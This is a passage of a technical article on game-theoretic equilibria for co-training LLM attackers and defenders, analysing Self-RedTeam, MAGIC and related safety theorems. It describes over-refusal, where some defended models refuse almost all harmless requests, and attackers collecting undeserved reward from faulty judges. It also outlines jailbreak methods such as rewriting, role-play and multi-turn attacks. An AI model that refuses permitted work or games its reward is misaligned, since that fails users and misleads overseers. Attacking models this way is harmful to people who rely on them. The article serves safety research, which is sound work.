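# Equilibrium concepts for training red-teaming models and defended models together

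## The game between a red-teaming model and the model it attacks

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile outsider does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, it mostly means writing inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to avoid. A user may talk the model into explaining how to commit a crime (a jailbreak), or a stranger may plant an instruction in a web page that the model then obeys (a prompt injection). People once did all of this by hand. Developers now also train a second language model to do it, and some train the two models together, each against the current version of the other, which is called co-training. The attacker earns reward when its inputs make the other model misbehave, and the defender earns reward for answering those inputs safely and ordinary requests helpfully. A judge,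 usually a third model, scores the results.

Two models with opposed rewards form a game in the mathematical sense. Several research groups justify co-training by what would hold at an equilibrium of that game, which is roughly a point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. For example, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive a safety guarantee from a Nash equilibrium, the best known kind, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Other kinds of equilibrium differ in who moves first and what each side knows when it moves, and a guarantee that holds under one can fail under another. Which kind fits co-training depends on the details of the game.

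### From fixed attack sets to joint training

Until about 2022, developers tested their models mainly on prompts that people had written. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the prompts instead. One model generates test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line instruction, drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test. The attacking model was then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded outputs more likely. This raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept repeating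 one successful question about what the target would do if nobody could see it.

The target model stayed fixed in those experiments, but Perez and colleagues proposed training the two models jointly. They also noted that an outsider needs only one attack to succeed, while the developer has to guard against all of them. Any theory of the game has to account for this asymmetry. But the developer's own red team can look for attacks before any outsider does.

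Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, took an intermediate step at Meta. They started from about 2,400 hand-written prompts and fine-tuned the attacker and target in alternating rounds. The attacker trained on its prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on its own answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness. Four rounds cut the rate of unsafe answers by up to 84.7%, though the target had little safety training to begin with. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) formalized the process as a game in which each side updates against the other's previous version. Work on attackers alone continued in parallel. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, generated a separate goal and scoring rule for each attack, largely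 to reduce the repetitiveness that Perez and colleagues had run into.

Current systems train both sides by reinforcement learning in one process. In Self-RedTeam, built by Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use two models because, they argue, being able to write harmful attacks makes a model unsafe as a defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, and Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use separate models. The method has reached production models too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained against a collection of defenders and then used in training GPT-5.6.

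### One round of co-training

In Self-RedTeam, for example, each round starts with a seed request from a pool of 26,000, half harmful and half benign. The harmful and benign seeds look similar on the surface. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, while a benign one might ask for a program that reads public government files.

The attacker rewrites the seed. It turns a harmful request into a stealthier version with the same intent, and a benign request into one that looks suspicious but is still innocent. Before writing, it reasons in a passage that the defender never sees. Models with safety training often refuse this rewriting task, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tune their attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting styles. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so that it also receives plain requests.

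The defender then answers the rewritten prompt, and must infer the intent behind it. A classifier called WildGuard acts as the judge and assigns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine the rewards. The defender gains *h* for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses *f* for the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of both amounts. It also earns a bonus when its rewriting keeps the seed's intent, since otherwise it could collect easy reward by changing the subject.

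The benign half of the pool keeps training from rewarding a useless model that refuses everything. If every seed were harmful, such a defender would earn *h* + *f* each time, the maximum, whatever the attacker did. With a half-and-half pool, blanket refusal earns *h* + *f* on the harmful prompts but only *h* − *f* on the benign ones, an average of *h*, while a defender that tells the two apart still earns *h* + *f*. Bullwinkel and colleagues score benign requests for helpfulness for the same reason. Over-refusal happens in practice. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a rival defence called LLM-LAT brought harmful answers close to zero on one Llama model, but on a test made of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

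The round ends with two updates. The training algorithm compares each output's reward with an average and makes the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the version that Wen and colleagues use, the defender writes a group of answers to one prompt, and answer *i* with reward *rᵢ* receives the score

(*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

They freeze the attacker while the defender trains in this way, then freeze the defender while the attacker writes a group of prompts for each seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also alternate between training the two models. Paulus and colleagues update both models at the same time. Their judge picks the better of two outputs instead of grading each one, because language models compare outputs more reliably than they grade them. Self-RedTeam applies both updates to its one shared model. A run of 200 such steps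 takes two to four hours on four GPUs, so co-training at this scale takes little compute.

### The terms of the game

A *player* is a participant that makes choices in the game to increase its own *payoff*, a number that depends on the outcome. Here the players are the attacker and the defender. The judge is not a player because it makes no strategic choices, but it determines the payoffs, so any error in the judge makes them wrong.

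A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing. The attacker's strategy *a* gives a probability to every prompt *x* it might write. The defender's strategy *d* gives, for every possible prompt, a probability to every answer *y*, and that includes prompts nobody ever sends. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's score for an exchange, high when the defender does well, the defender's expected payoff is

*V*(*a*, *d*) = the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) when *a* produces *x* and *d* produces *y*.

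A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent strategy. Each half of the alternating loop trains one model towards a best response to the other, which is frozen. A defended model that is a best response to the current attacker may do poorly once the attacker has been trained further.

A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions with set probabilities, while a pure strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. A language model that samples its words at random plays a mixed strategy. If the developer sets the sampling temperature to zero, the model always picks its most likely next word instead. Liu and colleagues train at temperature 1 and run their safety tests at temperature 0, so they train a mixed strategy and test something close to a pure one.

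In a *zero-sum* game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Such a game, if it is finite and the players may mix, has a single *value v*:

*v* = max over *d* of min over *a* of *V*(*a*, *d*) = min over *a* of max over *d* of *V*(*a*, *d*).

The defender has a strategy that guarantees it an average payoff of at least *v* against any attacker, and the attacker has a strategy that keeps any defender's average payoff to at most *v*. In a *general-sum* game, the two players' payoffs don't have to sum to zero, and there may be no such *v*.

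Researchers disagree about which of the two describes red-teaming. Self-RedTeam's central payoff is zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum attacker can win too easily, because a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish counts as a win when the reply is neither safe nor helpful. They instead reward their attacker for a compliant answer to a harmful seed and for a deflection of a benign one, so it gets no reward for gibberish and has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Their objection also seems to fit outside attackers, few of whom want gibberish. But their game is not zero-sum, so the tidy mathematics of the value no longer applies.

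### Two orders of moves

Within a conversation, the attacker moves first. Wen and colleagues build their formal model on this order, with the attacker selecting a prompt and the defender selecting an answer after seeing it. Moving second gives the defender an advantage because it can fit its answer to that prompt and ignore all the others the attacker might have sent.

The order reverses when a model is released. The developer fixes the model's weights and filters before release, and outside attackers can study the product only afterward. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) discusses this case alongside that of a security agency whose patrols attackers can observe before choosing a target. The first mover in such a game is called the leader and the second the follower. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, notes that a player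 who moves first can commit to a strategy and so change how the other responds. Moving second also has advantages. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that deletes government files, disguising the request as a clean-up job on a retired server. The same weights, message and reply can be analysed as a single conversation or as part of a model's release. In the conversation, the assistant has one message to deal with, and it does well if it notices the disguise and declines. In the release, the message is the fortieth wording the user has tried this week on a model that has not changed since it came out. The other thirty-nine failed, with no penalty to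 the user. The outcome that matters is then the worst answer that anyone can find a wording to elicit, and the developer cannot fix it before the next version.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, call the defender the leader even within a conversation, because they start each round with the model's reply and treat the attacker's next message as the response. Wen and colleagues start each round with the attacker's prompt. Both describe the same alternating dialogue, so the label "leader" means little unless a paper also states what the leader has committed to.

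The two orders also combine into one sequence, in which the developer fixes *d*, the outside attacker studies *d* and picks *x*, and *d* produces the answer. If training could perfect the answer to each prompt separately, the developer would lose nothing by fixing all the answers in advance, at least in a zero-sum game. The order of moves starts to matter when the defender cannot do its best on every prompt at once, for example because one set of weights has to handle all prompts and some protections are impractical to use on all of them.

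### A defender with one check per query

A small example makes the cost of such a limit exact. Suppose attacks come in two families, and the defender can afford one costly check per query, say a slow second model that looks for signs of one family. The check for family 1 stops every attack of family 1 and none of family 2, and the check for family 2 does the opposite. A missed attack of family 1 does harm 4, a missed attack of family 2 does harm 2. The game is zero-sum, the attacker has a single try, and the prompt does not reveal its family until the right check has run. The defender's losses are these:

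| | Attack from family 1 | Attack from family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for family 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Check for family 2 | 4 | 0 |

A defender that always checks for the more harmful family 1 loses 2, because an attacker who knows this uses family 2. Always checking for family 2 is worse and loses 4. Now let the defender check for family 1 with probability *c* and for family 2 otherwise. An attack from family 1 gets through with probability 1 − *c* and does expected harm 4(1 − *c*). An attack from family 2 does expected harm 2*c*. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the defender does best to make them equal:

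4(1 − *c*) = 2*c*, which gives *c* = 2/3 and a loss of 4/3.

Raising *c* makes family 2 the better attack, and lowering it makes family 1 better. The attacker can guarantee expected harm of 4/3 by using family 1 a third of the time, whichever check the defender runs. The value of the game is therefore a loss of 4/3 to the defender, a third less than the 2 it loses with its best fixed rule.

This result assumes that neither player knows the other's choice before making its own. The attacker may know the probability 2/3, as an outsider who has studied a released system closely might, but it must not know which check will run on its own query. If it did, it would always choose the unchecked family. A defender using the mixed strategy would then lose 2 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, an average of 8/3, and would do better to check for family 1 every time and lose 2. If instead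 the prompt revealed its family before the defender chose a check, the defender would lose nothing.

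## Nash equilibrium in the zero-sum red-teaming game

In the example with two checks, the defender does best to check for family 1 two thirds of the time, and the attacker to use family 1 one third of the time. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the expected harm is 4/3 whatever it switches to. A pair of strategies with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*. In terms of the defender's expected payoff *V*, the pair (*aₑ*, *dₑ*) is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game when

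*V*(*aₑ*, *d*) ≤ *V*(*aₑ*, *dₑ*) ≤ *V*(*a*, *dₑ*) for every attacker *a* and every defender *d*.

The left half means that no other defender does better against *aₑ*, and the right half means that no other attacker does better against *dₑ*.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium in the example. If the defender always checks for family 1, the attacker does best with family 2. The defender should then check for family 2, so the attacker should go back to family 1, and the cycle repeats. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which gives every finite two-player zero-sum game its value *v*, also implies that every such game has an equilibrium if the players can mix their choices. At any equilibrium, *dₑ* secures at least *v* against every attacker, including ones that never appeared in training, which is why the concept appeals to people who want safety guarantees.

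The theorem applies to language models in principle. Self-RedTeam caps its prompts at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 10^10,240 prompts of that length. This number is finite, so an equilibrium exists, though there are too many strategies to list.

### The safety theorem and its proof

For their theorem, Liu and colleagues use a simpler reward than the one in their training runs. The judge gives −1 to an unsafe response and something from 0 to 1 to a safe one, depending on its quality. A bare refusal gets 0, because it is safe but no help to anyone. Theorem 1 is then that if (*aₑ*, *dₑ*) is a Nash equilibrium, *dₑ* answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

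1. Suppose *dₑ* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt *x₀*, which scores −1.
2. Let *a₀* be the attacker that sends *x₀* every time. Then *V*(*a₀*, *dₑ*) = −1.
3. At an equilibrium *aₑ* does at least as well against *dₑ* as *a₀* does, so *V*(*aₑ*, *dₑ*) ≤ −1.
4. Let *d₀* be the defender that refuses everything. A refusal never scores below 0, so *V*(*aₑ*, *d₀*) ≥ 0.
5. The defender would therefore gain by switching from *dₑ* to *d₀*, so (*aₑ*, *dₑ*) was not an equilibrium after all.

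The conclusion covers prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, since it could have sent them. In a talk about the work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the paper's senior authors, concluded from this that the game at least points in the right direction for a provably safe model.

Step 1 assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A model that samples its words might answer *x₀* unsafely with probability *p* and otherwise give a safe answer worth *s*. Its expected score is then −*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. The proof shows only that this score is not negative, so *p* ≤ *s*/(1 + *s*). When refusal is the best safe answer, *s* is 0 and so is *p*. But if a good safe answer would earn 1, the model could be unsafe up to half the time and still satisfy the theorem. Wen and colleagues make the general point that the theorem guarantees safety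 only in expectation, and they choose a different equilibrium concept for that reason.

### The premises of the proof

Step 4 assumes that a refusal is always available and never harmful. This seems safe to assume for a chatbot, but less obviously so for an agent that stops halfway through a job, say after deleting the old copy of a file and before writing the new one. The rewards in the actual training runs also differ from the theorem's. In those runs, a refusal earns *h* + *f* on a harmful prompt and *h* − *f* on a benign one, while an unsafe answer earns at most *f* − *h*, so the same argument works as long as *h* is larger than *f*.

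Step 2 is more demanding, because the attacker must be able to send any *x₀*. The attacker in Self-RedTeam rewrites seeds from a fixed pool, and training penalizes it for drifting far from its starting model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled cases. Jaques expects co-training to push the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, co-training made the attacks more varied but left them far from covering that space. They compared their attacker with one trained against a frozen defender, and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, 86% of the time. The co-trained attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time, and its attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a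 measure of similarity in meaning. Still, five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of its attacks.

The theorem also relies on the judge to decide what is safe, and a judge can err in two directions. If it passes a harmful answer, the defender may go on giving that answer at equilibrium, since the attacker earns nothing for exposing it. If it marks a good answer as a failure, the attacker is rewarded for an attack that did not work and the defender learns to avoid good answers. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) documents undeserved wins of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where an attacker was trained against the filters around a financial assistant. Some attacks "evaded" a personal-data detector because they left out the data they were supposed to get past it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also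 credited attacks with breaking a policy that the reply had not broken. In the paper's hypothetical example, an attack aims to obtain a cake recipe. The reply gives away someone's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success. The reply is bad, but the reward reinforces an attack that did not achieve its goal.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains came from quirks of their judge, WildGuard. They retrained one model with a different judge, and 8 of 11 safety scores improved further. Attack success rates also fell when unrelated judges scored the attacks. This is decent evidence that the average gains are real, but it doesn't establish a guarantee about every prompt, because one harmful answer that the judge passes is enough to break such a guarantee. Paulus and colleagues hope that comparing pairs of answers will make these errors harder to exploit.

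The last premise concerns which strategies the defender may use. The proof considers only one alternative defender, which refuses everything, and even a tiny model can do that. But the bonuses that Self-RedTeam adds for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's intent are not zero-sum. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as constraints on the players and write that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game. For example, the attacker must remain able to produce benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign requests. Training imposes the constraints through soft penalties with a weight λ. The penalties become strict constraints as λ goes to infinity, and the error is bounded when λ is large but finite.

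This proof seems to overlook the game's constraints. The defender *d₀* refuses every request, including benign ones, so the constraints rule it out. The attacker *a₀* sends *x₀* whatever seed it receives, which breaks the rule about keeping the seed's intent. When *x₀* is a harmful prompt, one can repair the proof by letting the attacker send *x₀* only for harmful seeds and letting the defender refuse only harmful prompts. But the repaired proof assumes that the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, even though the attacker's job is to disguise the difference.

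### The equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything

A defender can also be safe without any training, simply by refusing every request. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a defender satisfies Theorem 1 too. The table compares three defenders, first with the theorem's scoring and then with the rewards from the training runs, using the example values *h* = 2 and *f* = 1.

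| Defender | Theorem: harmful prompt | Theorem: benign prompt | Training: harmful prompt | Training: benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

Under the theorem's scoring, the attacker never gains by sending a benign prompt, so it loses nothing by sending only harmful ones. Against that attacker, the useless defender and the ideal one both score 0, and neither can improve its score. Both are therefore equilibrium strategies, and the training signal is the same for each. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for multi-turn conversations when the payoff measures only safety on malicious requests.

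The training rewards remove this equilibrium. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker now does best to send benign prompts, which lower the defender's score from 3 to 1, and the defender then does better by answering them. The benign half of the seed pool ensures that such prompts appear. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to make safety a requirement instead of a payoff. The developer would then pick, among the defenders that never fail, the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness.

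The objection therefore applies more to the theorem than to the training. When La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on harmless requests that look dangerous, the share answered fell only from 96.0% to 93.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 98.4% to 96.8% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Models can still shift partway towards refusal. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the hidden reasoning step, and the share of benign requests written to look like attacks that it answered fell from 98% to 53%. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, who trained on conversations, found that a Gemma model's refusals of benign requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on one test set.

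### Why the attacker's strategy might not matter

A more basic difficulty comes from the defender's advantage of moving second within a conversation, which lets it choose the best answer to each prompt separately. La Malfa and colleagues derive this in the course of describing their ideal defender:

max over *d* of *V*(*a*, *d*) = the average, over prompts *x* from *a*, of max over *y* of *r*(*x*, *y*).

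The best answer *y* on the right depends only on *x*, not on how often the attacker sends it. Giving each prompt its best answer is therefore a best response to every possible attacker, and the defender doesn't need to work out what the attacker will do at equilibrium. If so, the equilibrium adds nothing to the instruction to answer every prompt well. The defender with two checks, by contrast, had to commit to a check before it knew which family it was facing.

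The attacker's strategy starts to matter again when the defended model cannot learn the best response to every prompt. Similarly, how likely a question is to appear on an exam does not change its right answer, but it does affect what a candidate with limited time should revise.

A defended model has limited capacity, so an update that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by self-play alone, and it won only 21% of comparisons with GPT-4o on a test of instruction-following. When they added training on ordinary conversation, the win rate rose to 38%, but the success rate of disguised harmful requests also rose, from 27% to 37%. If a model cannot do its best on both ordinary and harmful prompts, the right compromise depends on which prompts it will receive.

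Training also covers only some tens of thousands of the possible prompts, and an adaptive attacker can supply the ones the defended model currently gets wrong. This is probably the best practical argument for co-training, and it doesn't depend on reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing self-play with "defender-only" training on a fixed set of prompts. Both methods included the ordinary conversation data. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak that succeeded.

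| Model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play does better than defender-only training on every model, but the training seeds came from the same collection, and self-play also trained on 50% more samples. On a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, defender-only training was level or very slightly ahead on four of the five models. An adaptive attacker therefore seems to help, but unevenly. OpenAI made a similar comparison at larger scale, between self-play and training against frozen attackers, and found self-play the most scalable way to make its models more robust.

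The attacker's strategy matters most when intent is hidden. A tenant who has lost the key and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, in the same words. Suppose a share *q* of the people who send a certain prompt are malicious, an answer does harm *H* in their hands, and it brings a benefit *B* to everyone else. Answering is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, that is, when *q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

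If answering a malicious sender does nine times as much harm as answering an honest one does good, the model should answer only while fewer than 10% of the senders are malicious. That share depends on how many attackers choose this wording, so the model's best response depends on the attackers' strategy. Refusing also denies honest users an answer. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues prove that if the same prompt can be a fair question in one conversation and the final piece of an attack in another, a defender that sees only that prompt cannot both rule out failure and be of any use to the person asking the fair question.

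Self-RedTeam's reward mostly avoids this problem because it scores a refusal by the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, which both the judge and the defender can read. Wen and colleagues score refusals by the original seed, which their defender never receives.

### How close training comes to an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to it. The theorem would be of little use if training did not reach an equilibrium. The example with two checks gives one reason for caution, because players that take turns best-responding would repeat the same cycle forever.

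Sharing one set of weights between the two roles raises a further problem. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed, but a shared network cannot change one player without changing the other. According to La Malfa and colleagues, training after a successful defence makes the safe answer more likely and the attack that prompted it less likely, while training after a successful attack does the opposite. All of these updates change the same weights, and they argue that the model comes to avoid attacks it can already handle without finding stronger ones.

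To test this, they froze the base model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained separately. They then ran the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Against the untrained 3B and 7B models, the attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. They also succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% and 18% of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time against the defenders with separate adapters. The rates are rough because the sample is only 100 requests, but at the equilibrium of Theorem 1 no attacker would have succeeded. At 14 billion parameters, however, Self-RedTeam's defenders did better than those with separate adapters on four of six benchmarks of harmful requests.

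Liu and colleagues found that the share of harmless answers settled near 100% during self-play, which they take as a sign that training was heading for the safe region the theory predicts. But defender-only training also reached nearly perfect harmlessness, even sooner, which they attribute to overfitting. Since both kinds of training can produce a high score against the training opponent, that score cannot settle whether the defender is near an equilibrium.

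Attacks from outside the training loop are a better test, and Liu and colleagues ran three kinds on the Qwen models after self-play. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompt based on the replies, succeeded 11% to 19% of the time. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 11% to 45% of the time. Both deliver the attack in a single prompt, so Theorem 1 covers them, and both would fail at its equilibrium if the judges were right.

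X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, did far better. After training, it still succeeded 62% of the time against the 3B model (down from 88%), 80% against the 7B model (down from 88%) and 66% against the 14B model (down from 76%). It had ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests, which explains part of the gap with the score inside training. If one working plan is enough for success, and the plans succeed or fail independently, each needs to work only 9% to 15% of the time to produce these totals. That is still much more often than the training attacker succeeded by the end. X-Teaming also spreads each request over three turns, while the game in Theorem 1 ends after one.

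## Subgame perfection and conversations of many turns

A Nash equilibrium constrains the defender's answers much more strongly on prompts that the attacker sends than on other prompts. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, applies the same requirement to every prompt. A subgame is what remains of a game from a point at which the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. When each prompt gets a single answer, every possible prompt *x* starts a subgame in which only the defender has a move left. The defender must therefore give a best answer to every prompt, and the attacker must do as well as it can against that defender.

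Suppose an attacker can send a defender one of two prompts and wants the defender's score to be low. The hard prompt has no good answer, and the defender gives the best one available, which scores 0.5. The easy prompt has a safe and helpful answer that scores 1, but one time in ten the defender answers it unsafely and scores −1, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker always sends the hard prompt, because switching to the easy one would raise the defender's score. The defender cannot gain by changing its strategy either, because it already answers the hard prompt as well as it can and never receives the easy one. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, because in the subgame that starts with the easy prompt the defender could score 1 by always answering well.

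More generally, if the value of the game is *v* and the best answer to some prompt scores *s*, the defender in a Nash equilibrium can answer that prompt unsafely with any probability up to (*s* − *v*)/(1 + *s*), which is 25% here. The training attacker prefers the hard prompt because a mediocre answer lowers the defender's score, but an outside attacker who wants one unsafe answer gains nothing from mediocre ones and can send the easy prompt repeatedly. If each answer is unsafe with probability 10%, ten tries get at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

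Subgame perfection also rules out the refuse-everything equilibrium of Self-RedTeam's Theorem 1, because a benign prompt starts a subgame in which answering scores 1 and refusing scores 0.

### The theorem behind MAGIC

Wen and colleagues adopt subgame perfection for MAGIC because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, and because the concept yields a guarantee about each answer instead of an average. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has a refusal or some other safe fallback that scores at least 0. Then, at any subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer that the defender gives with positive probability scores at least 0, which is their definition of safe. The proof takes one prompt *x* at a time:

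1. Let *M* be the highest score that any answer to *x* can get. No mixture of answers can average more than *M*, and always giving the best answer achieves it.
2. The equilibrium defender plays a best response to *x*, so its average is *M*.
3. If it sometimes gave an answer worth less than *M*, its average would fall below *M*. Every answer it gives is therefore worth exactly *M*.
4. The fallback scores at least 0, so *M* is at least 0.

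MAGIC's training rewards satisfy the assumption. They have the same form as Self-RedTeam's, with *h* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, so even a mistaken refusal scores 0.5.

The attacker plays no part in this proof. The theorem amounts to the claim that a defender is safe if it gives the best available answer to every prompt, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a defender. A model that samples its words also gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so it can approach this equilibrium but cannot reach it unless the developer makes its output deterministic.

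### Alternating updates and prompts that never come up

Computing the equilibrium exactly is intractable, so Wen and colleagues approximate it by alternation, switching between the two models every 15 steps. While the attacker trains, the frozen defender stands in for the perfect defender of the theorem. While the defender trains, it maximizes

the average, over prompts *x* from the current attacker, of its expected score on *x*.

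Subgame perfection requires the defender to get the highest possible score on each prompt *x* separately, whereas training maximizes its average score over the prompts the attacker sends. The two goals agree on prompts that the attacker sends often, provided the model has the capacity to answer them all well. If the attacker never sends a prompt, the defender's answer to it doesn't affect the average. In the example with two prompts, no update improves the answer to the easy prompt once the attacker sends only the hard one. Alternation therefore pushes towards the conditions for a Nash equilibrium but doesn't enforce the extra condition that motivated the choice of subgame perfection.

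The defender's behaviour on unsampled prompts depends on how well it generalizes from the sampled ones. These are few, since 200 steps of 64 prompts cover at most 12,800, and they may become more alike during training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran co-training three times with a 14-billion-parameter attacker rewarded only for success, and measured how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning. After 24 attacker updates, this spread had fallen to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's, while success against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the spread first increased, so a shorter run could have given the opposite impression. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar collapse and tried two recent remedies, but neither solved it.

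MAGIC's attacker did find some new attacks. It was first fine-tuned on single rewriting styles, and during co-training it began to combine them, for example by adding a translation to a role-play. But Wen and colleagues report that its exploration depends heavily on that initial fine-tuning.

### MAGIC's results

Wen and colleagues compared their defenders with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. The table gives the results, in percent, on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama come from the Self-RedTeam paper.

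| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded: original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | Benign requests answered: original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.3 | 40.2 | 7.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.8 |

These are large gains, but for the Qwen models, Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and scored the tests. On 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of the original 7B model's answers as harmful and 1.9% of the MAGIC version's. GPT-4o rated 25.6% and 13.4% as harmful. The two judges' rates were nearly the same before training but differed by a factor of seven afterward. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer grading scale. The defender probably also learned to give answers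 that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe.

With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam against all five automated attack methods on the 7B model. The strongest attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, builds a library of strategies as it runs. It succeeded on 75.0% of requests against the original model, 66.9% against Self-RedTeam and 54.7% against MAGIC, whereas all five attacks would fail at the equilibrium of Theorem 3.2.

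The trained attacker is not at equilibrium either. Against the original Qwen model, it succeeded on 58.0% of 600 requests, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the MAGIC defender, it succeeded on 9.0%, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. At an equilibrium, no other attacker could do better than the trained one, but the untrained model did at least as well, and AutoDAN-Turbo did far better on a different set of requests. The stabilization that Wen and colleagues observe and call an equilibrium shows only that their two models have stopped making progress against each other.

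They also tested the method with parts removed. A 7B defender trained against a frozen attacker let through 12.7% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. But it also answered fewer benign requests. It answered 91.6% of the disguised ones, compared with 96.8% for full MAGIC, and 81.2% of the plain ones that merely sound dangerous, compared with 94.5%. A defender trained on plain requests without any attacker also let through 12.7% of disguised harmful requests, but it answered only 49.6% of disguised benign ones. In this experiment, co-training mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from benign ones.

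Conversations of several turns remained a weakness. When Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 158 requests, at least one of its ten plans succeeded for 94.9% of requests against the original 7B model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. Individual plans succeeded 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0% of the time, respectively. If each plan had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed for almost every request, so the MAGIC defender seems to be robust on about one request in seven and quite weak on the rest.

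### Looking ahead within a conversation

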